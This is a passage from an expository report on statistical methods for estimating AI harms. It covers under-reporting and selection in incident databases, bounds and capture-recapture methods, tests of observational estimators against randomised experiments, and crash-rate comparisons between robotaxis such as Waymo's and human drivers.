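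Abraham and colleagues conclude that the statistics alone aren't good enough and that a panel of experts should interpret them. To illustrate, they read the self-driving reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in California and Cruise's arrival in and withdrawal from the state. Experts can use incident records this way to find out when and where a deployment changed, but they need other data to estimate the change in risk.

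### When under-reporting cancels

An analyst who wants only a trend may not need to know the reporting probability. Between two years, the count changes by

(exposure₂/exposure₁) × (harm rate₂/harm rate₁) × (reporting probability₂/reporting probability₁)

If 2% of crises reach the record in both years, the last ratio is 1. A rise from 56 to 112 recorded crises then reflects a real doubling, even though the record misses 98% of crises. Two systems can be compared within one year in the same way if their harms are equally likely to reach the record. A reporting odds ratio can be used even if the two systems' harms are reported at different rates, because it cancels any under-reporting that affects all of one system's harms equally.

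Publicity violates the assumption. If a widely reported lawsuit leads other families to look through chat histories, the reporting probability might rise from 2% to 6%. The count would then rise from 56 to 168 with no change in the number of crises. Drug safety specialists call this stimulated reporting.

McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the Extent of Reporting to FDA*, studied reports of severe muscle breakdown in patients taking the statin cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug withdrawn in 2001. They compared these reports with the number of cases they would expect from a separate study of patients and from the drug's sales. They estimated that about 15% of cases reached the regulator before a warning letter to doctors and about 35% afterwards. That increase would more than double the number of reports even if the risk stayed the same.

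Warnings don't always increase reporting. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports before and after official safety alerts for 100 drugs. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and after 25 sham alerts, which were dates chosen for comparison. Analysts therefore can't apply a standard correction whenever a product is in the news. They need evidence about how that product was being reported at the time.

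AI incidents seem particularly prone to selective reporting because many records start with a lawsuit or a news story. McGregor describes a March 2026 verdict in which a jury held Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 further lawsuits pending. Verdicts like this could encourage victims to come forward but discourage companies from keeping records, so it is unclear whether reporting would rise or fall overall.

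Companies' disclosure habits have changed too. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for 68% of incidents in 2022, the company's filings never mentioned that type of risk, before or after the incident. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. The finding concerns general warnings, not reports of particular incidents, but it makes it hard to assume that the probability of reporting is constant. Comparing two chatbots over the same months would remove the effect of a change that affected both equally, but not the effect of a lawsuit that names only one of them.

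### Modelling who enters the record

*Double machine learning for sample selection models* (Bia, Huber and Lafférs, 2020) extends DML to data in which some outcomes are missing. It applies the method to Job Corps, an American training programme, to estimate how training affects wages, which are observed only for people with jobs.

The method adds a third prediction to the usual two. Besides predicting exposure and outcome, the analyst predicts S, which is 1 if a person's outcome is observed and 0 if it is missing. In the notation of the doubly robust formula, the average outcome if everybody were exposed is

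average of [ℓ(1,X) + D × S × (Y − ℓ(1,X))/(m(X) × π(1,X))]

Here π(1,X) is the chance of observing the outcome of an exposed person with characteristics X. The model ℓ(1,X) is trained only on data from people whose outcomes are known. A corresponding formula gives the average outcome if nobody were exposed, and the difference between the two averages is the effect. If researchers survey chatbot users and only half of the vulnerable ones reply, each vulnerable user who replies counts double in the correction, on top of the usual weight for exposure.

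This works if people whose outcomes are missing fare no differently from others with the same exposure and measured characteristics. Every kind of person must also have some chance of being observed. Bia and colleagues state that observation must neither affect the outcome nor be affected by it.

Incident records violate this last condition completely, because they include a person's outcome only if it was a crisis. Suppose an analyst has a list of all two million people, with their vulnerability and chatbot use, and fills in outcomes from the newspaper archive. Every known outcome is a crisis, so the outcome model predicts a crisis for everyone, with or without the chatbot. The estimated effect is therefore zero, even if the chatbot tripled the risk.

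Bia and colleagues also consider selection that depends on something unmeasured. For example, people in a crisis may be less likely to answer a survey. The analyst then needs an instrument that changes the chance of an answer but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Researchers could create one by randomly choosing who receives extra reminders.

The reporting funnel has several steps. In *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model*, Dolgikh and Potanin (2025) propose estimators that account for multiple selection steps. In one of their examples, researchers learn what share of income a household spends on food only if the household answers separate questions about income and spending. An interviewer's age or education might affect whether people answer but is unrelated to how much they spend. In simulations, ignoring the multiple steps could produce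 a large bias, which the new estimators avoided.

An election week that crowds out other news could serve as an instrument for press coverage. Newspapers would report fewer crises that week, although the election might also distress some people. Even a perfect instrument would not provide outcomes for the people who stayed well. These methods are better suited to a survey or medical follow-up of chatbot users that loses some participants.

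### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed a way to avoid assumptions about missing outcomes. The analyst calculates the effect twice, first filling in the missing outcomes with values that make it as small as possible, then with values that make it as large as possible. The true effect must lie between the two results if the observed outcomes are correct.

Incident records omit almost everyone's outcome. The archive shows 56 crises among a million users, and the outcomes of the other 999,944 are unknown. The risk of a crisis among all users could therefore be anything from 0.056 per 1,000 to 1,000 per 1,000. The range for non-users is just as wide, so the records are consistent with the chatbot causing a crisis in nearly everyone or preventing one in nearly everyone.

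Even an excellent survey would leave wide bounds on the effect when the harm is rare. Suppose 95% of both groups answer, and the crisis rates among them are 2.8 and 1.45 per 1,000. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 5% in each group could have had crises, so the chatbot's effect, even ignoring confounding, could be anything from 49 fewer crises per 1,000 people to 51 more. For the bounds to be useful, a study would have to lose far fewer than one person in a thousand.

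Limits on the reporting ratio are more informative. If the archive shows a relative risk of 38.6, and users' crises are between 10 and 40 times as likely to appear in it as non-users' crises, a complete record would show a relative risk between 0.97 and 3.9. To conclude that users have more crises, the analyst must be confident that the reporting ratio is below the observed relative risk, here 38.6. A relative risk of 39 may therefore be weak evidence where press coverage is very uneven, and one of 1.5 may be convincing where nearly every harm is reported for both groups. The analyst has to get the limits from a source other than the archive.

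### Overlap between databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching another batch. If few of the second batch carry a mark, there must be many fish that nobody has caught. Applied to two lists of harms, this method, called capture-recapture, gives

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B)/number on both

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a harm more or less likely to be on the other, and that all harms have a similar chance of appearing on a list. It also needs a fixed population of harms and accurate matching between the lists.

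In the funnel at the start of this section, 112 crises among users become public. Suppose two databases each find half of them independently. Each has 56 crises, and 28 are in both, so the estimated total is 56 × 56/28, or 112, which is the number of crises in public sources. The other 2,688 had no chance of entering either database, so this method can't detect them.

AI incident databases have this weakness. Paeth and colleagues say that the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC index public reports similar to those in the AIID, though by different methods. Even within the published cases, the databases are probably not independent, because all of them are likely to include a sensational story. If 42 crises were in both databases instead of 28, the estimate would fall to about 75, which is below the number in public sources.

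Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. To combine the three databases, Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an AIID identifier or a link to the same article. They then used a language model to compare descriptions, with instructions to keep records separate when a match was uncertain. This is a sensible way to avoid false merges, but it leaves some duplicates. If the matching missed 7 of the 28 shared crises, the estimate would rise from 112 to 149.

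A list that didn't depend on the press would be much more useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private data from their policyholders. If the database recorded each incident's source, analysts could compare insurance claims with the AIID. The two lists would still be somewhat related, since a large claim can lead to a lawsuit and then a news story. Harms to people without insurance could also be missing from both.

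### Auditing the record

An audit measures the reporting probability directly. The investigator finds harms through a source that doesn't depend on the record, such as hospital admissions, and checks how many of those harms the record contains. The source must be complete, or at least representative, and the investigator must be able to match events in it to events in the record. To compare users with non-users, the investigator also needs the source to show who had used the chatbot.

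The comparison of the AIID with California's collision reports comes close to an audit, but it used monthly totals and phases, so it doesn't show what share of the reported collisions reached the AIID. Researchers would have to match individual collisions to find that share. They could do this for self-driving cars because the law requires companies to report collisions, although companies may fail to report some. No comparable list exists for harms from chatbots or hiring software.

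A reporting ratio is also hard to measure when records are rare. Suppose investigators use hospital files to identify 1,000 crises among users and 1,000 among non-users, then find 20 of the users' crises and 1 of the non-users' in the newspaper archive. The estimated ratio is 20, which matches the true ratio, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 150. Checking all 1,450 of the year's crises among non-users would barely help, because the archive would probably include only one or two of them.

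The hospital files in this audit could instead supply the cases for a case-population study, which would not need the archive. An audit is most useful when investigators can check only one region and want to correct records from others. They must assume that journalists, victims and companies behave the same way in all these regions. An audit done before a major lawsuit might be of little use for correcting records from the year after it.

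## How close do these methods come to randomised experiments?

Even if an investigator solves the reporting problem, for instance with hospital files that cover every crisis among users and non-users, an unmeasured confounder could still bias the estimate, and the investigator could not detect this from the files. Researchers assess how much this matters in practice by testing the methods on questions that a randomised experiment has already answered.

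An experiment assigns people at random to receive something or go without it, so the two groups differ only by chance. To test an observational method, researchers replace the experiment's control group with people who were not randomly assigned, adjust for the measured differences, and see how close the new estimate comes to the experimental one. In the invented example, a company that gave the chatbot to a random half of applicants would find a relative risk of about 1. Comparing ordinary users with non-users gives 1.93, and the test would show how much adjusting for a particular set of variables lowers that figure.

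### LaLonde's test

Robert LaLonde published the best-known test of this kind in 1986. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reproduces his results and reanalyses the data. LaLonde used an American programme that gave up to 12 months of job training to people with very poor prospects, such as former prisoners and high school dropouts. In the experiment, training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the 425 men in the control group with men from national surveys and applied the regression methods of the day.

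With 2,490 men from one survey, the estimated effect was −$8,067 after adjustment for age, education and race. Adding earlier earnings and the other available variables changed it to −$1,228, so a programme that helped people still appeared to hurt them. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data did little to identify the better estimates.

The survey men were a poor substitute for the control group. In 1975 they had earned an average of about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* (2025) attributes the failure to this lack of overlap rather than to an inherent flaw in observational methods.

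Imbens and Xu tested that idea by trimming the data. They took a subset of the trainees whose 1974 earnings were also known, dropped those with no counterpart in the surveys, and matched each of the others to one similar man. They then applied a range of modern methods, including DML. With one survey, the estimates clustered around the experimental result of $1,911. With the other, the estimates were all negative while the corresponding experimental result was $306, although the samples were so small that chance could explain the gap.

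Even the success was probably luck, because the methods failed a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The experimental data gave roughly zero, as they should. Every method that used men from surveys as the comparison group gave a large negative estimate, even after trimming, so the trainees still differed from their matches in some way that the adjustment had missed.

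A study of Massachusetts lottery players passed the same kind of test. Its six years of pre-draw earnings data probably captured most of what distinguished the big winners from the others. Imbens and Xu conclude that modern methods can be highly credible when the groups overlap and placebo tests support unconfoundedness. They advise researchers to first find out how people came to be exposed, and to trim the sample where overlap is poor, which often matters more than the choice of estimator.

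An analyst could run a placebo test on the invented chatbot by counting crises in the year before its launch. If people's risks were the same before the launch as after it, future users would have had 2,800 crises and everyone else 1,450, a relative risk of 1.93. The chatbot could not have caused that difference, so the test would reveal the confounding even if nobody had measured vulnerability. Passing the test would be less conclusive than failing it, because a later event, such as a bereavement, could lead someone to the chatbot and also cause a crisis without affecting the previous year's records.

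### 663 advertising experiments

LaLonde's surveys recorded only about ten useful facts about each person, whereas Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) had more than 5,000 in *Close Enough?*. They analysed 663 Facebook advertising experiments in the United States that began between November 2019 and March 2020, with a median of 7.4 million users per experiment.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a group of users who would never see the advertisement. The rest were eligible to see it, and in the median experiment 77% of them did. To imitate an advertiser who had run no experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the random control group and compared eligible users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who didn't. They adjusted for differences between these two groups with DML, using neural networks for the predictions, and separately with a matching method that compares users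 with similar predicted chances of exposure.

They measured the advertisement's effect as "lift", the percentage by which it raised the rate of some action among the people who saw it. The table gives the median lifts.

| Action | Experiment | DML | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
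| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% is a relative risk of 1.05. For the final steps, the median relative risk was 1.05 in the experiments and 1.24 with DML, so an analyst who trusted DML would have credited the advertisements with several times their real effect. DML differed significantly from the experiment in about three-quarters of the 1,673 combinations of experiment and outcome.

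DML beat a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users about 80% of the time, and in more than half of cases it removed at least half the error. But the remaining error varied too much to correct by subtraction. For example, among middle steps with a true lift of around 56%, the median DML estimate was only 23%.

### A problem with the data

Gordon and colleagues think that this was more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They attribute it to how Facebook decides who sees each advertisement. Every opportunity to show one triggers an auction, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the advertisement and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. People who are already likely to buy are therefore more likely to see the advertisement. People who spend more time on Facebook also see more advertisements, and they tend to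 do more of everything else online.

The researchers had much of the information used in these decisions, but only as a snapshot. Most of the user characteristics dated from the Sunday before the campaign, and Facebook's prediction came from the first auction in which the advertisement competed for each user. The predictions kept changing for the rest of the campaign, which typically lasted about a month. The data didn't include those changes, so no learner could recover them.

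Overlap was less of a problem than in LaLonde's data. Whether someone sees an advertisement depends partly on chance, such as how far they scroll or whether the advertiser has used up its daily budget, so similar users could end up in either the exposed or the unexposed group.

To make the adjustment work, Facebook would have had to log every auction in enough detail to predict whether the advertisement would take part, whether it would win, and whether the user would then see it, and to keep those logs until the campaign ended. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and Gordon and colleagues doubt that any platform could justify the expense when experiments are cheaper. They did not test whether full logs would have solved the problem. They cite one encouraging case, in which the researcher Tunuguntla built a separate bidding system,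 recorded the details of each bid and recovered the result of an experiment.

DML was more accurate in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. It was also more accurate when few people would have taken the action without the advertisement, and when more eligible users had not seen it, which provided a larger comparison group. Its average error was still high in all these settings.

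### Two tests from 2026

In 2024, Fuhr and colleagues reviewed six evaluations of DML, only two of which, including the Facebook study, used randomised trials as the benchmark. Newer tests have given better results.

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, returned to LaLonde's subject with 37 randomised trials of job training and employment programmes. They replaced each control group with DML using boosted trees, trained on the tax records of American adults who had not taken part. One programme, Year Up United, raised annual earnings by $9,627 according to its trial and by $10,116 according to DML. Across the 37 trials, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93.

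The typical bias was $1,717 a year. With sampling error included, DML's typical error was $2,073, compared with $2,126 for the trials themselves, which are unbiased but small. The DML figure assumes that an observational study would include more participants than a trial does. With the same participants it was $2,257, so it is safer to call the two methods about equally accurate than to call DML the winner. A statistical test firmly rejected the idea that DML was unbiased in every trial, but the bias was small beside the differences between programmes, whose true effects had a standard deviation of $5,699. (Chetty also leads an organisation that builds on these methods to invest in training programmes.)

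Chetty and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see which ones made it work. LaLonde's regression, applied to the same 37 trials, had a typical bias of $4,485. DML had a typical bias of $10,603 with only demographic information and $3,822 with only work histories. A linear regression with all the variables and a very large sample still had a bias of $2,698. The method needed detailed histories, a very large sample and a flexible model together.

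DML still overestimated what adults would have earned without training in the year they enrolled. Adults often sign up because they have just lost a job, which their earlier tax records can't predict. The later estimates were more accurate because the setback was temporary, and the main comparison covered years two to five after enrolment. In a study of chatbots, if people start using one during a sudden personal crisis, the harm of interest may come within weeks, when this kind of error is largest.

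The test closest to an AI deployment comes from Microsoft. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) studied how a Windows feature affected two measures of performance, whose details Microsoft keeps secret. In December 2022, the company switched the feature on for a random set of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. Of 445,286 computers in the second group, 4.5% had the feature on.

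All five methods the researchers tried agreed with the experiment, within the margin of error, on a general measure that the feature wasn't designed to change. To get this agreement, the researchers first excluded 32% of the computers to improve overlap and tuned the learners to the data. With badly tuned learners, the doubly robust estimator did no better than a raw comparison.

Every method failed to match the experiment on the measure that the feature was meant to change. The experiment showed a fall of 43 percentage points, and the closest observational estimate was a fall of 54. The methods probably failed because a confounder was missing. Microsoft's standard list of user and device characteristics explained only about 13% of the variation in general performance, and among computers with the feature, it predicted the targeted measure hardly better than chance.

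Sensitivity analysis would not have revealed the bias. To cancel the biased estimate completely, a missing confounder would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome, compared with 1.3% for the accurate estimate. The analysis correctly indicated that the large effect was not zero, but a real effect can still be a fifth smaller than the estimate. The observational data were more useful for ranking groups of computers. They gave the right order from most to least affected, even though they overstated the effect in every group.

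### From advertisements to AI deployments

AI companies also use algorithms to decide which model and system prompt handle a conversation. Suppose a chatbot company sends conversations with distressed users to a more cautious model. That model will be associated with more crises, just as Facebook's advertisements were associated with purchases that would have happened anyway. To adjust for this, an analyst would need a log of which model and system prompt handled each conversation, which rule selected them, and what information the rule used at that moment. Outsiders would need the company's help to get these records. Gordon and Zettelmeyer became part-time Facebook employees to get access to its data, and Moakler works for its parent company, Meta.

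Even a perfect log would be useless for this comparison if the company sent every distressed user to the cautious model, because there would be no overlap: no distressed users would have used the other model. The company would have to assign some of them at random. It could do this for two versions of its own chatbot, since it controls which version each person gets. Comparing users with non-users is harder because people decide whether to open a chatbot, often for reasons that no company records.

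The Facebook results suggest that DML might work best for harms that almost never happen without AI, such as court filings that cite invented cases. If almost nobody in the comparison group comes to harm, differences between the groups can bias the estimate only slightly. Mental health crises are common enough without chatbots for confounding to matter a great deal.

All these tests also used outcome records that did not depend on exposure, which studies of AI harm usually lack. Code on the advertisers' websites reported purchases whether or not the buyer had seen the advertisement, and employers report wages to the tax authorities whether or not a worker has taken a course. If a harm is more likely to be reported when a chatbot was involved, that selection would add to the errors measured in these tests.

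An analyst also can't assume that DML will be as accurate for chatbots as it was for job training. Chetty and colleagues say that their estimate of the bias applies only to similar programmes and people, and that other fields need their own experiments. Gordon and colleagues included only outcomes with at least 5,000 recorded actions among the eligible users. Experiments on rare harms would have to be very large. In the invented example, crises affect about 2 people in 1,000 each year. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase would need about 1.5 million people for a year, which a large platform could easily run. For a harm that affects one person in 100,000, it would need about 330 million people for a year.

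A smaller experiment could not measure such a harm, so it could not show whether DML had measured it correctly. Checking DML against an experiment on something more common, such as poor sleep, would not guarantee that it was accurate for the rare harm. In the Windows data, the same method, applied to the same computers with the same controls, gave a correct estimate for one outcome and an incorrect estimate for the other.

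## What have crash records shown about automated driving?

Automated driving probably has better records of harm than any other use of AI. US law requires companies to report crashes, the largest robotaxi company publishes the miles its cars drive, and human drivers in the same cities provide a comparison group. Researchers can therefore calculate a relative risk, which they can't do from an AI incident database. None of the studies described here is a randomised experiment, so the reliability of each result depends on how similar the human-driven and automated miles are.

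### The federal reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and most recently amended it in 2025. The order covers automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An ADS is meant to do all the driving, at least in certain places and conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human has to watch the road the whole time.

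NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash meets one of these criteria:

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
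| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Within 5 days | No duty |
| Probably more than $1,000 of property damage | Monthly | No duty |
| Less property damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No duty |

Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. Unlike Europe's AI Act, the order requires a report whether or not the company has found a likely causal link. A company must report a crash it learns about from a news story or lawsuit, even if it has not verified the account.

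Until June 2025, the order set no minimum amount of damage for reporting ADS crashes, and one company reported a car that had scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. Reports could therefore fall after that date even if the cars were no safer.

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that one company may report more crashes than another simply because its vehicles cover many more miles or have better telemetry, the equipment that sends crash data back to the manufacturer. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential. Without it, an outsider may be able to link a crash only to a brand, not to a particular deployment.

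*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used early mileage data from San Francisco to compare two robotaxi companies with human ride-hail drivers. Cruise had significantly more crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had fewer. A single average for robotaxis would have hidden this difference. Total crash counts would have made Cruise look safer, because from 2021 to 2024 it had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, compared with Waymo's 64.

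### The Autosteer dispute

Incomplete mileage data can mislead as much as having no mileage data. In January 2017, NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. It reported that the crash rate had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles to 0.8, after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane.

Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, obtained the data through a freedom of information lawsuit and published a reanalysis in 2019. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records for the periods before and after installation. Among those cars, the rate of airbag deployments rose by 59% after installation. The firm concluded that the 40% fall resulted from how NHTSA had handled the missing mileage.

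For example, suppose 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and 10,000 miles after it, and the fleet has one crash in each period. The rate is one crash per million miles both times. If half the cars have no mileage reading from before the update, and the analyst counts their missing miles as zero, the earlier rate doubles to two per million, and the update appears to have halved the risk.

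Tesla objected that the reanalysis had excluded most of the cars. This is a fair criticism of the 59% figure, since the 13% of cars with complete records may not have been typical, but it doesn't make the original estimate any more reliable. Both calculations also compared cars before and after they received Autosteer, whether or not drivers switched it on. NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective the technology was.

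### Waymo and human drivers

The most detailed independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles in that time, and humans drove 222 billion.

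The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports about automated vehicles from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They read the narratives and excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving the car. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these.

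| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Relative risk (Waymo/human) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Causing non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

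Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The two rear-end rows cover collisions between two vehicles. The study included only three cyclist crashes, too few to show whether Waymo was safer or more dangerous than human drivers around cyclists.

The adjustment for confounders was simple and used no machine learning. Waymo's cars did not travel on motorways without a human driver during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues improved overlap by removing motorway crashes and miles from the human data.

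Location could also bias the result, because more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix and humans drove a larger share of theirs in Los Angeles. If Waymo had crashed at each city's human rate, it would have had about 192 crashes. It had 64, or 67% fewer, so the mix of cities makes almost no difference.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes. The human data for San Francisco cover the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous per mile than the suburbs, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage there.

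An unmeasured confounder would have to be strong to explain the overall result. A relative risk of 0.32 means that humans crashed 3.1 times as often, which gives an E-value of about 5.7, compared with 3.3 in the chatbot example. Road speed is one possible confounder, because 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers could not adjust for it because nobody publishes miles by speed limit for both groups.

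Waymo's own researchers reported similar results in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano and colleagues), which covered 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists, respectively. The cyclist figure looks very different from the IIHS study's, but it counts only crashes with injuries, while the three IIHS cases could include minor contact.

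The company has since updated its figures several times. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles. By September the total was 271 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Waymo had for the first time converted its results into a number of crashes avoided, which it put at 841 crashes with injuries.

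The estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes is much less certain than the percentages. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.28. Over 271 million miles, that difference gives about 330 fewer injury crashes, although the percentage reduction is almost the same. Waymo's published method adds an estimate of unreported human crashes, which raises the number of crashes its cars can avoid. The two estimates also use different mixes of cities and years.

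### Crashes that human drivers don't report

Human drivers don't report roughly half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Robotaxi companies report nearly everything because they risk penalties if they don't. This difference in reporting makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

The IIHS data show how large this effect is. Before the researchers removed minor crashes, they had 372 involving Waymo's driverless cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. Humans had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. These rates give a relative risk of 1.8, which would make Waymo appear almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. With the minor crashes removed, the relative risk is 0.32.

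Researchers have three main ways to make the records comparable. They can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, which assumes those crashes resemble the minor ones companies report. They can count only crashes that are hard to leave unreported, such as those in which an airbag deploys, but this greatly reduces the sample. Or they can remove minor robotaxi crashes, as Teoh and colleagues did, which depends on judgements about short, often vague narratives.

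Only large errors in those judgements would reverse the result. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of its 308 minor crashes. The federal data showed police involvement in 16% of the crashes they rejected across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes belonged in the comparison, its relative risk would rise to about 0.56, still well below 1.

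### Insurance claims

Researchers who use insurance data don't have to guess what people tell the police. Di Lillo and colleagues, whose team included Waymo researchers, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, adjusting the human figures by postal area. Liability claims are demands for payment from people who say the insured party was responsible for their loss.

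*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the larger of their two studies, which covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage can't be due mainly to its cars being newer.

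Claims also have selection problems. People might be more willing to claim against a large company than against another driver, or less willing if they know its cameras recorded the crash. Claims partly reflect who was to blame, so counting them doesn't measure the same thing as counting all crashes. Robotaxis that brake sharply and get hit from behind may generate few claims against their owners, even if human drivers would have avoided the crashes.

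*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before insurers price automated miles differently. Insurers cannot work out how much each claim will cost from a relative risk for claims.

### Objections to the Waymo results

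The evidence depends on Waymo's own mileage figures. The IIHS researchers chose their own human benchmark but had no other source for Waymo's driverless miles. The difference in crash rates would disappear only if the true mileage were less than a third of the published figure, which seems unlikely. Smaller errors would matter more in San Francisco, where the difference was smaller.

Critics also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues agree that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies. This limitation doesn't make the estimate wrong for the places where the cars drove.

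Robotaxis often drive empty, which further complicates injury comparisons. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but add that it may also be a real benefit to the public. Both descriptions are reasonable, because fewer people are injured per mile, but a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi doesn't benefit from other cars being empty. If the empty trips add traffic, they could cancel out the public benefit.

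The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, which is appropriate if robotaxis replace an average mix of human driving. If they mostly replace trips with professional ride-hail drivers, a benchmark like Chen and Shladover's is more relevant.

The IIHS study also has too little evidence on deaths. Its human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so cars with the same risk would be in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo's cars were in none, but cars only as safe as the human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same result.

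### What a sample of crashes can show

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so researchers have also looked for methods that need only crash data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types in the federal ADS reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model sorted the ADS narratives into standard crash types.

Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, with a ratio between 0.19 and 0.56 depending on the definitions. For crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was between 0.23 and 0.46. The second result is less certain because the federal data provide no direct way to check how accurately the model identified these crashes.

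Like a reporting odds ratio, the mix of crashes doesn't show how often they happen. But the available mileage data support Jang's result. In the IIHS study, Waymo's relative risk was 0.15 for single-vehicle crashes and 0.32 for all crashes, so the single-vehicle share of its crashes was about half that of human drivers.

Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, which treats the vehicles that others hit as a rough sample of the traffic. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. The method would exaggerate the automated cars' safety if they braked abruptly and caused others to hit them. The IIHS mileage data are some evidence against this, because other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars no more often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers.

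An older study shows how easily readers can misinterpret a sample of crashes. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. According to Jang, the study found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most scenarios, but crashed 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning.

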